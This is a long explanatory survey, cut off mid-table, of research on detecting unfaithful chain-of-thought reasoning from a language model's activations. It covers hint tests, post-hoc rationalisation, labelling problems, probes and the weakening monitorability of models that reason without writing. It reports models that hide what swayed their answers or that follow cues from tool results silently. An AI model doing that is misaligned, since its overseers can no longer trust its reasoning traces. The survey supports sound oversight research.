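# Detecting unfaithful chain-of-thought reasoning from a language model's internals

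## What unfaithful reasoning is, and what can be read inside a model

A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Most recent models write out some reasoning, called the chain of thought (CoT), before they answer. One instance of this text is called a trace. A trace is faithful if it reflects what actually produced the answer, and unfaithful if it leaves that out or misstates it. Anyone who oversees a model by reading its traces relies on them to be at least roughly faithful, but since 2023 researchers have found many unfaithful ones in experiments. Some researchers have therefore tried to detect unfaithful reasoning from the numbers a model computes while it writes. Such detectors are called white-box because they need access to the model's internals as well as its output.

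### How a model writes out its reasoning

In an example from *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, by Barez, Wu and colleagues, a user asks a model for the perimeter of a right triangle with legs of 5 cm and 12 cm, and tells it to think step by step. The model writes that it needs the third side, adds 25 and 144 to get 169, takes the square root to get 13, and adds the three sides to get 30 cm.

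The model produces every token in that answer in the same way. It takes in all the text so far, including what it has already written, and computes a probability for each possible next token. A sampling step picks one and appends it. Once "169" is written, it is part of the input from which the model computes "13", so the written steps can help produce the answer, much as scratch paper does. But they don't have to. The steps come before the answer, but as Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) write in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, "this sequential relationship does not imply a causal one". The model might have arrived at 30 while it was still processing the question, in which case the written step using Pythagoras' theorem played no part in producing the answer.

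Barez and colleagues point out that if the prompt also includes the false line "5 cm + 12 cm + 13 cm = 32 cm", a model may copy 32 into its last step without indicating that the number came from the prompt.

### Faithful, correct, plausible, useful

Faithfulness is a separate property from correctness. Suppose a model is asked for the perimeter of a right triangle with legs 5 and 12. If it writes 5 + 12 + 13 = 29 and answers 29 because of that mistake, the trace is still faithful, since it shows how the model got its answer. If the model retrieves 30 from a memorised exercise and then writes out a correct solution using Pythagoras, the trace is unfaithful. This matches the definition that Lanham and colleagues take from Jacovi and Goldberg, under which reasoning is faithful if it "accurately represents the reasoning process behind the model's prediction". Barez and colleagues also want a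 faithful trace to be procedurally sound, which would make the 29 trace unfaithful. The older definition, from Jacovi and Goldberg, seems better for detection, because the stricter one would require a detector to flag arithmetic errors even when the trace shows how the model reached its answer.

Plausibility is how convincing a trace looks to a reader. *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* (2024), following Agarwal and colleagues, distinguishes it from faithfulness. A reader can judge plausibility from the text alone. The memorised-exercise trace is entirely plausible, and rereading it will not reveal that it is unfaithful.

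Another property of a trace is its usefulness to a monitor. A text monitor is a second language model that reads the trace and judges it. The *Technical primer* (2026) from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, defines monitorability as the degree to which an overseer can tell what a system is doing and whether it is working as intended. A trace can leave out most of the internal computation and still disclose the one thing an overseer cares about, such as a plan to delete a file. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) attributes roughly this argument to Baker and colleagues, and attributes to Meek and colleagues the converse, that traces can look faithful and still omit a factor the monitor needed. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) documents such cases, in which the trace asserts no false cause but a reader could not have predicted from it what the model went on to do.

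### Four things that go by the name "unfaithful"

The most studied case involves a hint, which is material in the prompt that points to one answer. The model gives the hinted answer, would have given a different one without the hint, and writes a trace that never mentions the hint. The triangle with the 32 is an example. An experimenter needs at least two runs to establish a case, one with the hint and one without, because the definition depends on what the model would otherwise have answered.

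Post-hoc reasoning is reasoning a model writes after it has already settled on an answer internally. This can happen without a hint in the prompt if the question is easy. Lanham and colleagues note that post-hoc reasoning can still be faithful. For example, a model could use Pythagoras' theorem to work out the answer 30 before writing anything, then write down that same method. But they worry that nothing forces the written reasoning to be faithful, since the answer will be the same whatever the model writes.

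Reasoning is performative when the text keeps deliberating ("wait, let me check the other option") even though the model's internal state already assigns nearly all the probability to one answer. A trace may start with real work and become performative partway through, once the model has settled on an answer. Text that justifies a settled answer without expressing doubt is post-hoc but not performative.

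Finally, the written steps may fail to support the conclusion. In one version of the triangle problem, a model writes that the hypotenuse is 16, then uses "the hypotenuse length of 13" in its sum and gets the right total. The 13 did not come from the written steps. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues, 2025) describes a related pattern on hard mathematics problems, called unfaithful illogical shortcuts. The model reaches a correct answer through a clearly illogical step and does not flag it. In a separate run, the same model classifies that step as illogical, which rules out the explanation that it cannot tell a bad step from a good one.

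A detector for one of these kinds of unfaithfulness may not detect another. One that detects the influence of planted hints will find nothing on an easy science question with no hint in the prompt, even if the model had its answer before the first sentence. A method that decodes the answer early will flag that case, but it can miss a model that works sentence by sentence towards a hinted answer it had not settled on at the start. A checker of logical steps will pass a flawless derivation that played no part in the result. A reported success rate for "detecting unfaithfulness" therefore means little unless the reader knows which kinds the test included.

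### History: the behavioural evidence, 2023 to 2025

The early evidence came only from models' behaviour, and those models are now old. In 2023 Turpin and colleagues rearranged multiple-choice prompts so that the correct option was always in the same position. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 often followed the pattern, even when it led to a wrong answer, and justified their answers in detail without ever mentioning it. Barez and colleagues report that accuracy fell by as much as 36% on a suite of tasks.

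The same year, Lanham and colleagues edited the reasoning itself. Using a 175-billion-parameter assistant on eight multiple-choice tasks, they cut each trace off after every sentence and asked for the answer at that point. On three sets of mostly school-level science questions, the full trace changed the answer less than 10% of the time. On AQuA, a set of algebra word problems, it did so more than 60% of the time. They also added mistakes to the traces. In one AQuA question, 30% of a population owns a television and 24% of those owners have at least four, so the correct answer is 7.2%. When they changed the 24 to 20 in the trace, the model computed 6%, which was not an option, and chose 4.67%. The written reasoning clearly affected its answer in this case. Larger models produced less faithful reasoning on most of the tasks, and the researchers suggest that a model may rely less on the written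 steps when it can do the task without them.

Chen and colleagues (2025) inserted six types of hint into exam questions given to models trained to reason at length. When a hint influenced the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%, and the unfaithful traces were longer than the faithful ones. Young, who reports those figures, repeated the design in 2026 on 12 open-weight models (models whose weights anyone can download) and found acknowledgment rates from 39.7% to 89.9%. Rates also differed by type of hint. Across the 12 models, the rate was 53.9% for hints that appeal to the user's opinion and 35.5% for "consistency" hints. The low rates from 2025 therefore don't generalize to all reasoning models, and one model's rate is poor evidence of another's.

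Arcuschin and colleagues tested 15 models without using hints. They asked 4,834 pairs of reversed questions, such as "Is X bigger than Y?" and "Is Y bigger than X?", where giving the same answer to both is a contradiction. When asked whether the Ajay River in India lies south of the Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina, Gemini 2.5 Flash answered No in 198 of 200 runs. The justification given in the trace printed in the paper is that the places are in different hemispheres. With the places swapped, the model again answered No in 126 of 200 runs, and the justification in the printed trace is that "south of" has no real meaning between continents.

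A pair counted as unfaithful only if the model's accuracy on the two versions differed by at least 50 percentage points, the model leaned towards Yes or No across the whole group of similar questions, and the correct answer to the version it did worse on went against that lean. By this strict standard, the rate of unfaithful pairs was 13.49% for GPT-4o-mini, 0.37% for DeepSeek-R1 and 0.04% (two pairs) for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking.

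Arcuschin and colleagues acknowledge that behaviour alone cannot fully settle whether a trace is unfaithful. The swapped wording might lead a model to recall different facts, in which case the trace would be a faithful record of inconsistent recall. From outside, this looks the same as a model that leans towards No and then finds reasons for it. Part of their evidence for the second explanation comes from inside the models, where they found the lean towards Yes or No partly encoded before any reasoning appeared.

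### Models that need the page less

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) recommended that developers invest in reading traces, but called the method imperfect and warned that it might be fragile. Later evidence supports the warning. In December 2026, AISI, which tests models before their release, announced that several of the properties that make systems monitorable are weakening (*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, 2026). The technical report behind the announcement, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), adds that some are weakening faster than AISI had expected.

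One of those properties is a model's need to write out its reasoning. 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the AISI tests, gives the figures for mathematics. Without written working, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while earlier models in the tests had managed problems of about six minutes at most. A separate study, *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon*, covers a wider set of tasks and estimates the task length, in human working time, at which the model fails half the time without a CoT. It puts that length between 8 minutes and an hour, probably 15 to 40 minutes. The estimate is rough because Astra came close to the limit of what the test could measure. Using data up to April 2026, the same forecasters had expected the figure to be about 30 minutes by the end of the decade.

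The trend has an identifiable cause, which developers will not readily give up. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), by Wang and colleagues, links reasoning without a CoT to lower perplexity in the base model. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts unseen text, and lowering it is a major aim of pretraining. Some architectural changes have the same effect. draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, collects further evidence for the link and notes reports that Astra is a looped transformer, which runs its computation through the same layers repeatedly.

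None of this proves that current traces are unfaithful. A model that can solve a problem silently may still write down accurately how it solved it, and OpenAI calls its own measures imperfect proxies for monitorability. But the company's direct evaluations support the same concern. The Astra model card, quoted by The Stack, reports "a substantial decrease" in CoT monitorability compared with earlier models. A text monitor cannot read reasoning that the model never writes down. That reasoning must still happen somewhere in the model's computation, which is the main argument for looking there. It may not yet be possible to read it well enough, though. Tomek Korbak of OpenAI said in a post, also quoted by The Stack, that CoT monitoring "has no good substitute now".

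### Activations, probes and AUROC

A language model is a stack of layers. For each token in the text, the model starts with a vector, which is just a long list of numbers, and passes it up through the stack. Each layer takes in the current vector, together with information from earlier tokens, computes an output, and adds that output to the vector:

new vector = old vector + layer's output

The running vector is called the residual stream. After the last layer, the model converts it into probabilities for the next token. All the numbers the model computes along the way are its activations. Meta's Llama 3.1 70B has 80 layers and a residual stream of 8,192 numbers, so the residual stream alone produces about 655,000 activations per token.

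Unlike a trace, they come with no meaning attached. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes written reasoning as in a sense "pre-interpreted", since it arrives in sentences. For activations somebody has to supply the interpretation, and the simplest tool for the job is a linear probe. This is a small classifier that takes the vector x at one layer and one token and computes

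score = w·x + b

Here w is a list of weights, one for each number in x, and b is a constant. The dot product w·x multiplies each number by its weight and adds up the results. Suppose the residual stream had only three numbers, x = (2.0, −1.0, 0.5), and the probe had w = (0.8, 0.4, −1.0) and b = −0.2. The score would be 1.6 − 0.4 − 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.5. If the researcher trained the probe to give positive scores to unfaithful traces, the probe narrowly classifies this trace as unfaithful.

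To find w and b, the researcher records activations from many traces with known labels and uses an algorithm to choose the values that best separate the two groups. A linear probe with more weights than training examples, such as thousands of weights and a few hundred traces, can nearly always separate the groups perfectly, even when the labels are random. Only its accuracy on traces left out of training is therefore informative. If that accuracy is high, the information can be decoded from the activations, but it takes a further experiment to show that the model uses it.

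The usual measure of success is AUROC, the chance that a detector scores a random positive case above a random negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.0. For example, if three unfaithful traces score 2.1, 0.5 and −0.3, and three faithful ones score 0.2, −0.9 and −1.4, there are nine pairs of one unfaithful and one faithful trace. The unfaithful trace scores higher in all of them except −0.3 against 0.2, so the AUROC is 8/9, or about 0.89.

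That number depends only on the ranking. Using the detector also requires choosing a threshold. With the threshold at zero, it would catch two of the three unfaithful traces and raise one false alarm. Before anyone can fit a probe or compute an AUROC, someone must label the traces as faithful or unfaithful, and reading them is not enough to do that.

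## Deciding which reasoning traces count as unfaithful

Mislabeled reasoning traces harm a detector in both training and testing. Nobody can directly observe what produced a model's answer, so every label relies on a proxy. Four proxies are in common use.

| Source of the label | A trace counts as unfaithful if | What it can get wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Paired prompts | a hint changed the answer and the trace leaves the hint out | The answer may have changed by chance |
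| Human annotation | expert readers judge that the steps do not account for the answer | A convincing trace passes even if the model never relied on it |
| Instructed justification | the researcher gave the model the answer and asked for reasoning to support it | The model may solve the problem properly anyway |
| Tasks with known steps | the trace omits or contradicts a step the task requires | The model may have found a shortcut that the designer missed |

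### One question, with and without a hint

The right triangle with legs of 5 cm and 12 cm can serve as an example again, now in a multiple-choice question about its perimeter: (A) 30, (B) 32, (C) 34, (D) 60. The experimenter asks the question once unchanged, then again with an added sentence saying that a Stanford professor believes the answer is B. The two answers together determine which case applies.

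| Answer without the hint | Answer with the hint | Case |
|---|---|---|
| A | B | Motivated: the model switched to the hinted answer |
| B | B | Aligned: it would have given that answer anyway |
| A | A | Resistant: it kept its own answer |
| A | C | None of these: the answer changed, but not to the hinted one |

For motivated cases only, a judge then checks whether the second trace acknowledges the professor at all. If it doesn't, the trace counts as unfaithful.

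Young followed this procedure with six kinds of hint, all pointing to a wrong answer. Five were written: the professor hint, a claim that the model had picked the option in an earlier conversation, a tag containing an answer key, a note about what the automatic grader expects, and an answer supposedly obtained by unauthorised access. The sixth reordered the options without adding any text. The five written hints produced 10,276 motivated cases across 12 models.

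The scheme does not detect influence that leaves the answer unchanged. In an aligned case, the model may have stopped calculating and copied the professor, and the label would not show it.

### When the answer would have changed anyway

Because of sampling, the same prompt can give different answers on different runs. Suppose a model answers 30 in 70% of runs and 32 in the other 30%, and ignores the professor's hint. The chance that it answers 30 in the run without the hint and 32 in the run with it is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21, so about a fifth of such pairs would look motivated even though the hint had no effect.

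In *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness*, Angdembay, Aryal and Rahimi (2026) gave mathematics problems to two small open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B. When a model got a problem wrong, they asked again and added a user's tentative suggestion of the correct answer. They counted a trace as hint-induced if the model now gave that answer and the trace never referred to the suggestion. This produced 185 such traces for Llama and 70 for Qwen.

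They then gave Llama its 185 problems once more without the hint. It solved 59% of them in this single fresh attempt. Llama failed two fresh attempts in a row on only 47 of its 185 problems, and Qwen on 20 of its 70.

The labels in that 59% may still be correct, since the hint may have produced the answer in the recorded run. But the model could reach the answer without the hint on most of these problems, and one pair of runs cannot show whether the hint produced it. Angdembay and colleagues therefore claim only that the sampled answer differed when the hint was present and that the trace did not mention the hint. They call it "an inference" that the model started from the answer and worked backwards.

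Hinting at the correct answer makes the problem worse, because a model that happens to get the question right on its second attempt looks as if it followed the hint. *CRoS* (2026), a paper on training models to reason more faithfully, describes a more careful test that hints at wrong answers and uses only questions the model gets right without the hint. The questions are also open-ended, so the model is unlikely to guess the hinted answer. Young instead set the sampling temperature to zero, which removes most of the randomness. Even then, adding a sentence to the prompt could change an answer that was already close to changing, whatever the sentence said. Running each prompt many times and comparing how often the model gives the hinted answer with and without the hint would address the problem more directly.

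Another flaw is harder to fix with more sampling. In Angdembay and colleagues' data, the faithful examples come from problems the model solved on the first attempt and the unfaithful ones from problems it failed. A detector trained on this data could score well by learning to recognise hard problems instead of unfaithful reasoning.

### Who decides whether the trace mentions the hint

The second half of the label depends on a judge, usually another language model. Young used two classifiers on the same 10,276 cases. One was Claude Sonnet 4, which had to decide whether the trace depended on the hint to reach its answer. The other searched for key phrases first and sent the remaining traces to a panel of three models. These are the percentages of traces that each counted as acknowledging the hint:

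| Hint | Claude Sonnet 4 | Key phrases, then panel |
|---|---|---|
| Model's supposed earlier answer | 35.5 | 68.6 |
| Professor's opinion | 53.9 | 97.3 |
| Answer key in a tag | 69.9 | 60.4 |
| Grader's expected answer | 77.7 | 80.6 |
| Unauthorised access | 79.4 | 88.4 |
| All five | 69.7 | 82.6 |

For the professor hint, one classifier labels nearly half the traces unfaithful and the other labels almost none. The models' ranking also changes between classifiers in the published figures, although Young writes that it stays stable. Qwen3.5-27B ranks seventh of 12 under Sonnet and first under the other classifier, while OLMo-3.1-32B-Think drops from third to ninth.

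The rate also varies between studies. Young reports 74.8% for DeepSeek-R1, while Chen and colleagues reported 39% a year earlier. Young suggests that the gap comes from more explicit hints, a broader definition of acknowledgment and possible updates to the model. The rate also depends on which text the judge reads. By a rough keyword count, about 87.5% of the influenced responses mentioned the hint in the reasoning, but only 28.6% mentioned it in the answer shown to the user. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero.

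A stricter test gives less reassuring results. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (Gema, Rajani and colleagues, 2026) introduced FACE-Eval, a set of 5,000 prompts containing clues to a user's preferences, plus 100 controls without them. In one scenario, the user wants advice on a county board's vote about resettling Afghan refugees. The clue to the user's politics appears either in the user's message or in a tool's output, such as email search results. It is either a plain summary or raw material from which the model must infer the preference.

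Here the trace has to record a decision to tailor the answer to the clue, not just mention the clue. Gema and colleagues define the verbalized commitment rate as the share of preference-following answers whose traces do this. All 15 open-weight models they tested, with up to 1.6 trillion parameters, had a lower rate when the clue was in raw material than in a summary, and when it was in a tool result than in the user's message. The difference between message and tool result ranged from 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 to 77 for OLMo 3.1-32B.

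A low rate is not always a large problem, because a model may seldom follow the clue at all. So they also compute

unverbalized adoption = share of answers that follow the clue × (1 − verbalized commitment rate)

If a model follows the clue in half its answers and records the decision in 40% of those, its rate of unverbalized adoption (following the clue without recording it) is 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3. OLMo rarely follows clues in tool results, so its rate there is low even though it seldom records following them. GPT-OSS often follows these clues and seldom records doing so. For every model, unverbalized adoption was 3 to 21 points higher for clues in tool results than for clues in user messages. The standard test puts the clue in the user's message, so it may overestimate the faithfulness of agents that read email and files.

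In FACE-Eval, too, answers can match the clue by chance. Pooled over the models, between 43% and 58% of answers matched the clue, but each issue has two sides, so some of those answers would have taken the user's side anyway. Gema and colleagues reduce this problem by counting a case only if the same model took no firm position without the clue. *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues, 2026) reuses the FACE-Eval prompts and adjusts its monitor's hit rate because the clue causes only some of the matching answers.

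### Is silence about a hint unfaithful?

Even if we could judge perfectly whether a trace discloses a hint, people would still disagree about whether omitting it makes the trace unfaithful. In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) argue that the hint test confuses unfaithfulness with incompleteness. A trace compresses a large parallel computation into a few sentences, so it has to leave things out. In their view, omitting the hint doesn't show that the rest of the trace is false.

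They first reproduced the usual result. Across three small models, three sets of fairly easy questions and three kinds of hint, the hint test marked at least 80% of the traces as unfaithful. They then ran other tests on the same traces.

One test replaced the whole trace with three dots and checked whether the answer changed. If it did, the trace had affected the answer and was counted as faithful. By this standard, more than 20% of the supposedly unfaithful traces were faithful in many settings, and up to 60% in one setting.

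Another test used unlearning, which means adjusting a model's weights to remove a particular reasoning step. A trace passed if unlearning any one of its steps changed the model's answer. At least half the eligible traces from Llama-3.2-3B passed. But the test is lenient, since one step is enough, and it can only use cases in which the model reaches the hinted answer even without writing a trace.

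They also asked whether models would mention the hint if they had more chances. For each question they drew 128 samples and kept the n samples that switched to the hinted answer. If c of those mention the hint, the chance that at least one of k randomly chosen samples mentions it is

faithful@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. With the professor hint, Gemma-3-4B reached almost 0.9 at k = 16. The two Llama models stayed below 0.5. For hints in metadata, or in black squares marking the answer, the curves of all three hardly rose. Zaman and Srivastava take the steep rise for the professor as a sign that the traces were incomplete.

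This is the weakest part of Zaman and Srivastava's case. If 10 of 100 switched traces mention the professor, faithful@16 is 0.84, but someone overseeing the model normally sees one trace, which nine times out of ten won't mention the professor. Sampling more traces raises the score without making any single trace more complete. Zaman and Srivastava reply to the charge of cherry-picking that disclosure at random would have produced similar growth for every kind of hint, but it need not. If a model mentions black squares in one run out of a thousand, the score after sixteen runs is still less than 2%, and the curve looks flat.

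Their strongest evidence comes from mediation analysis, which splits the effect of a hint into a part that goes through the trace and a part that doesn't. Let p(prompt, trace) be the probability of the hinted answer, given a prompt and a trace placed after it. Then

direct effect = p(hinted prompt, original trace) − p(original prompt, original trace)

indirect effect = p(original prompt, hinted trace) − p(original prompt, original trace)

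Suppose the model gives the answer 32 a probability of 0.05 with neither the hint nor the hinted trace, 0.35 with only the hint, and 0.45 with only the trace written under the hint's influence. The hint's direct effect is then 0.30, and its indirect effect, through the trace, is 0.40. For the professor hint, the indirect effect was reliably above zero in all three small models and on all three sets of questions. The traces therefore helped lead the models to the hinted answer, even though they did not name the hint. The pattern varied in larger models. In Qwen-3-32B, traces written under the metadata hint made the hinted answer less likely.

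A defender of the hint test can accept all of this. A trace might give the hypotenuse as 15 and add 5, 12 and 15 to get 32. Even after a prompt that doesn't mention the professor, that trace would make the model more likely to answer 32, because its steps lead there. The trace therefore helps produce the answer, but a reader would attribute the error to a slip with Pythagoras's theorem and not suspect the professor's influence. Zaman and Srivastava's own analysis of the models' internals also supports this defence. When they decoded intermediate activations into words, "Stanford" or "professor" sometimes ranked among the top five candidates at places such as the start of a new step, in traces where neither word appeared.

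They also report that their judge of whether a trace mentions the hint had only 36% precision and 31% recall against their own annotations. But they got the same findings when they repeated the first two tests on traces containing no hint words.

Both sides could accept the narrower claim that a trace is incomplete when it doesn't mention something that changed the answer, but that this omission doesn't show that the written steps had no effect. For an overseer, the omission is usually what matters. A detector trained on these labels is best described as a detector of undisclosed influence, since the labels mark whether the trace left out something that changed the answer.

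Lewis-Lim and colleagues measure how much a trace helps another model predict the first model's answers to related questions, which doesn't depend on disclosure. If the predictor is right 60% of the time without the trace and 72% with it, the trace closes 0.12 / 0.40, or 30%, of the gap to perfect prediction. The models in their study initially scored 30 to 38%. Training them to write shorter traces significantly lowered this score in 11 of 15 settings, mostly because their answers became less consistent, but disclosure of hints mostly didn't fall. The two measures evidently track different things. Prediction gain is also an average over many questions, so it can't be used to label a single trace.

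### Asking expert readers

Human annotation needs no hint, so it can cover ordinary questions. The main collection is *FaithCoT-Bench* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2025), which uses 378 questions on logic, algebra, biomedicine and common misconceptions. Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen-2.5-7B, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash answered them. The version of the data that Angdembay and colleagues analysed has 1,303 traces with complete labels.

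Two experts in language-model reasoning labelled every trace separately, then discussed the cases where they disagreed or were unsure. They then checked each other's labels and discarded any traces they could not settle. Their final agreement, corrected for chance, ranged from 0.81 to 0.97 across areas, where 1 is perfect agreement.

The experts could only read the text. Shen and colleagues state that the internal reasoning is unobservable, so they rely on eight visible signs. Four of these, such as explaining the chosen option at length and barely discussing the others, suggest post-hoc reasoning. The other four suggest a broken chain of reasoning, and the most frequent is skipping a necessary step.

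One published example shows how uncertain a judgment of unfaithfulness can be. A model has to say what "coma" originally stood for. It writes that the word comes from the Greek for deep sleep, concludes that it never stood for anything, and picks that option, which is correct. The experts marked the trace as unfaithful on the grounds that it overturned earlier reasoning without explanation, but it is hard to find such a reversal in the printed steps.

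High agreement shows that two people applied the same criteria, but those criteria may not identify the traces that misreport the model's computation. Annotators would label a flawless derivation faithful even if the model had memorised the answer, and they might label a trace unfaithful because it left out one step the model did, even if it reported the rest accurately. These labels therefore tend to measure plausibility more than faithfulness.

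### Wrong answers and unfaithful traces

Angdembay and colleagues checked what a detector has to do to score well on these labels. They first split the traces by whether the answer was right.

| | Faithful | Unfaithful |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer | 682 | 107 |
| Wrong answer | 281 | 233 |

Of the 340 unfaithful traces, 233 (69%) end in a wrong answer. Labeling every trace with a wrong answer unfaithful would catch those 233 but also wrongly flag 281 of the 963 faithful traces (29%). For a yes-or-no signal like this, AUROC is (1 + hit rate − false-alarm rate) / 2, which is 0.70 here. Angdembay and colleagues report 0.696 on the 633 traces for which every signal was available. This baseline isn't a usable detector because it needs the answer key, but any proposed detector of unfaithfulness should beat it.

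None of the automatic metrics they tried did. They also used a fixed prompt that defined unfaithfulness and asked GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, to score each trace from 0 to 100. They gave it the question, the options and the trace, but not the correct answer. The table gives AUROCs for the metrics on the 633 traces and for GPT-4o-mini on all 1,303.

| Signal | All traces | Right answers | Wrong answers |
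|---|---|---|---|
| Answer is wrong | 0.696 | – | – |
| Step removal, used as intended | 0.349 | 0.333 | 0.470 |
| Number of steps the earlier text does not support | 0.569 | 0.626 | 0.541 |
| Length of the trace | 0.575 | 0.622 | 0.547 |
| Prompted judge | 0.782 | 0.830 | 0.679 |

The last two columns matter most because they separate right answers from wrong ones, so a signal can't score well in either just by spotting wrong answers. The judge does well on right answers but drops to 0.679 on wrong ones. Even that pooled figure overstates its performance, since it scores between 0.60 and 0.66 on each of the four models separately. The metrics do no better than chance on wrong answers. The count of unsupported steps looks useful on right answers, but it mostly reflects length, and it also falls to chance when divided by the number of steps.

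The judge's lead is also somewhat suspect. Its prompt defines unfaithfulness in much the same terms as the experts' guidelines, and the judge reads the same text as the experts, so its score partly measures how well it agrees with the two of them. A white-box detector would lose points on this benchmark for flagging real misreporting in a trace that reads smoothly.

The 69% figure has two problems. First, the data have changed between versions. In their paper, Shen and colleagues count 204 unfaithful traces with wrong answers and 185 with right ones, which puts the share with wrong answers at 52%. Second, the online documentation reversed the codes for right and wrong answers until July 2026, so anyone who relied on it would have swapped the two groups.

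The other worry is that the experts may have known which answers were correct. Their instructions say that correctness is not the issue, and list only the question, the trace and the final answer as material to read. But an expert can often see that an algebra answer is wrong, and may then read its reasoning less charitably. Angdembay and colleagues acknowledge this, and reply that the contrast between right and wrong answers remains if they use the experts' plain faithful-or-unfaithful label instead of the four-way code. That helps little, since the same experts supplied both. Their better reply is that the step-removal metric also fails on their hint data, where no annotator was involved and every answer is correct. The worry still applies to the 69% figure, which they present as a fact about the benchmark only.

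### A metric that points the wrong way

The step-removal metric rests on a natural idea. If the model really used its written steps, deleting one should disturb the answer. For a trace with T steps and final answer a, the score is

faithfulness = (1/T) × Σ |P(a | whole trace) − P(a | trace without step i)|

where the sum runs over all the steps. Suppose a model gives the perimeter as 30 with probability 0.95 after its full three-step trace, and with probabilities 0.93, 0.90 and 0.94 when one step is missing. The differences are 0.02, 0.05 and 0.01, and the score is about 0.03. Now take the trace that miscalculates its way to 32. The probability of 32 might be 0.90 with all the steps and 0.50, 0.40 and 0.60 without one of them, for a score of 0.40. The metric would rate the second trace as much more faithful.

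The real data showed a similar pattern. Faithful traces with right answers had the lowest average score of any group (0.230), and unfaithful traces with right answers had the highest (0.405). The metric's AUROC was 0.349, which is worse than chance, so the metric would have done better with its scores reversed.

Angdembay and colleagues' explanation is that a model that can solve the problem fills in the missing step itself, so deleting the step doesn't affect its answer. When the reasoning is a rationalisation, the answer depends only on the text, so deleting part of it weakens the answer. If so, the metric measures how much the answer depends on the text, which is a different property from faithfulness.

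That explanation fits the averages, but the inversion may also come partly from a disagreement about which kind of unfaithfulness to count. Lanham and colleagues worried about traces that the model doesn't need, and a trace looks like one of these if the answer stays the same after every deletion. The experts couldn't see this by reading the trace. The repeat on the hint data, where the metric scored 0.389 for Llama and 0.251 for Qwen, doesn't settle which explanation is right. Its faithful traces all come from problems the model could already solve, so deletion should have little effect on them, as Angdembay and colleagues acknowledge.

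Either way, the result weakens one of Zaman and Srivastava's arguments. Their test with three dots also treats an answer's dependence on the trace as a sign of faithfulness, but an answer may depend more on a trace that rationalises it than on an honest one.

### Labels by construction

Researchers who want thousands of examples can generate them. Angdembay and colleagues had seven models solve mathematics problems normally and kept the correct solutions as faithful examples. To create unfaithful examples, they told the same model the correct answer and asked it for convincing steps leading there. Both kinds of trace end in the same correct answer, and the activations are recorded from text with the instruction removed, so neither correctness nor the wording of the prompt reveals the label.

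The model certainly had the answer before it wrote anything, but the "unfaithful" label may still be wrong. A model asked to justify 30 may do the calculation, in which case the trace describes work it really did. Writing a justification on request may also differ from producing one unprompted. Probes trained on these examples did not generalize to the traces that human experts had marked as unfaithful.

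The remaining approach is to build tasks whose necessary intermediate steps are known. A prompt could list fifty boxes, each containing a numbered key, and fifty lockers that the keys open. To say which locker the key in box 12 opens, the model has to find the key first, and it can't have memorised the answer. If the trace names the wrong key and then the right locker, the written step did not produce the answer. This approach doesn't require a hint or a reader to judge the trace's style.

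The method works only if the designer has removed any shortcuts. If only one locker holds a musical instrument and the question asks which instrument, the model can answer without finding the key. Even without shortcuts, knowing that the model must have found the key doesn't reveal when it did. It may have found the key while reading the prompt and written the step down afterwards, which would make the trace accurate but post-hoc.

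In *Faithfulness Metrics Don't Measure Faithfulness* (2026), Gur-Arieh, Marasović and Geva tested the metrics against constructed ground truth. According to Angdembay and colleagues, metrics based on altering the trace scored below chance in that test too. Human annotators' judgments can't explain that result.

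## Decoding the answer before the reasoning is written

A model that already has its answer when it begins to write may not need the steps it writes. A direct test is to train a probe to predict the model's final answer from its activations at that moment. This avoids much of the difficulty of getting labels, because each label is the model's own answer, which appears at the end of the response.

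### A probe made from two averages

Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, did this for yes-or-no questions. Their prompts ended with "Let's think step by step:", and they recorded the residual stream at the colon, the last token before the model's own text. They let the model finish, sorted the recorded vectors by whether it eventually answered yes or no, and averaged each group. The probe is the difference between the averages:

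w = mean of the yes vectors − mean of the no vectors

To score a new question, they took the vector x at the colon and computed its cosine similarity with w:

score = (x·w) / (|x| |w|)

Here |x| is the length of x. The score runs from −1 to 1, and a high score means x points in the "yes" direction.

Suppose the residual stream had only two numbers, with a yes average of (2, 1) and a no average of (0, 1). Then w = (2, 0), since the averages differ only in the first number. For a new question with x = (1.5, 2), x·w is 3, |x| is 2.5 and |w| is 2, so the score is 3/(2.5 × 2) = 0.6.

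Researchers call this a difference-of-means probe. It is less prone to overfitting than a probe found by searching over thousands of weights, because it relies on only two averages.

Cox and colleagues tested five instruction-tuned models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters on four tasks, each with 500 training and 500 test questions. The models had to spot anachronisms (such as Ralph speaking into his iPhone at Iwo Jima), check a claim about the order of three objects, judge whether an action is socially acceptable, and judge whether a sentence about sport is plausible. They randomized the order of the two answer options so that the probe could not succeed by predicting the letter A or B. The table gives the AUROC at the best layer and, in brackets, the model's accuracy gain from writing out its reasoning, in percentage points.

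| Model | Anachronisms | Logical deduction | Social judgment | Sports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
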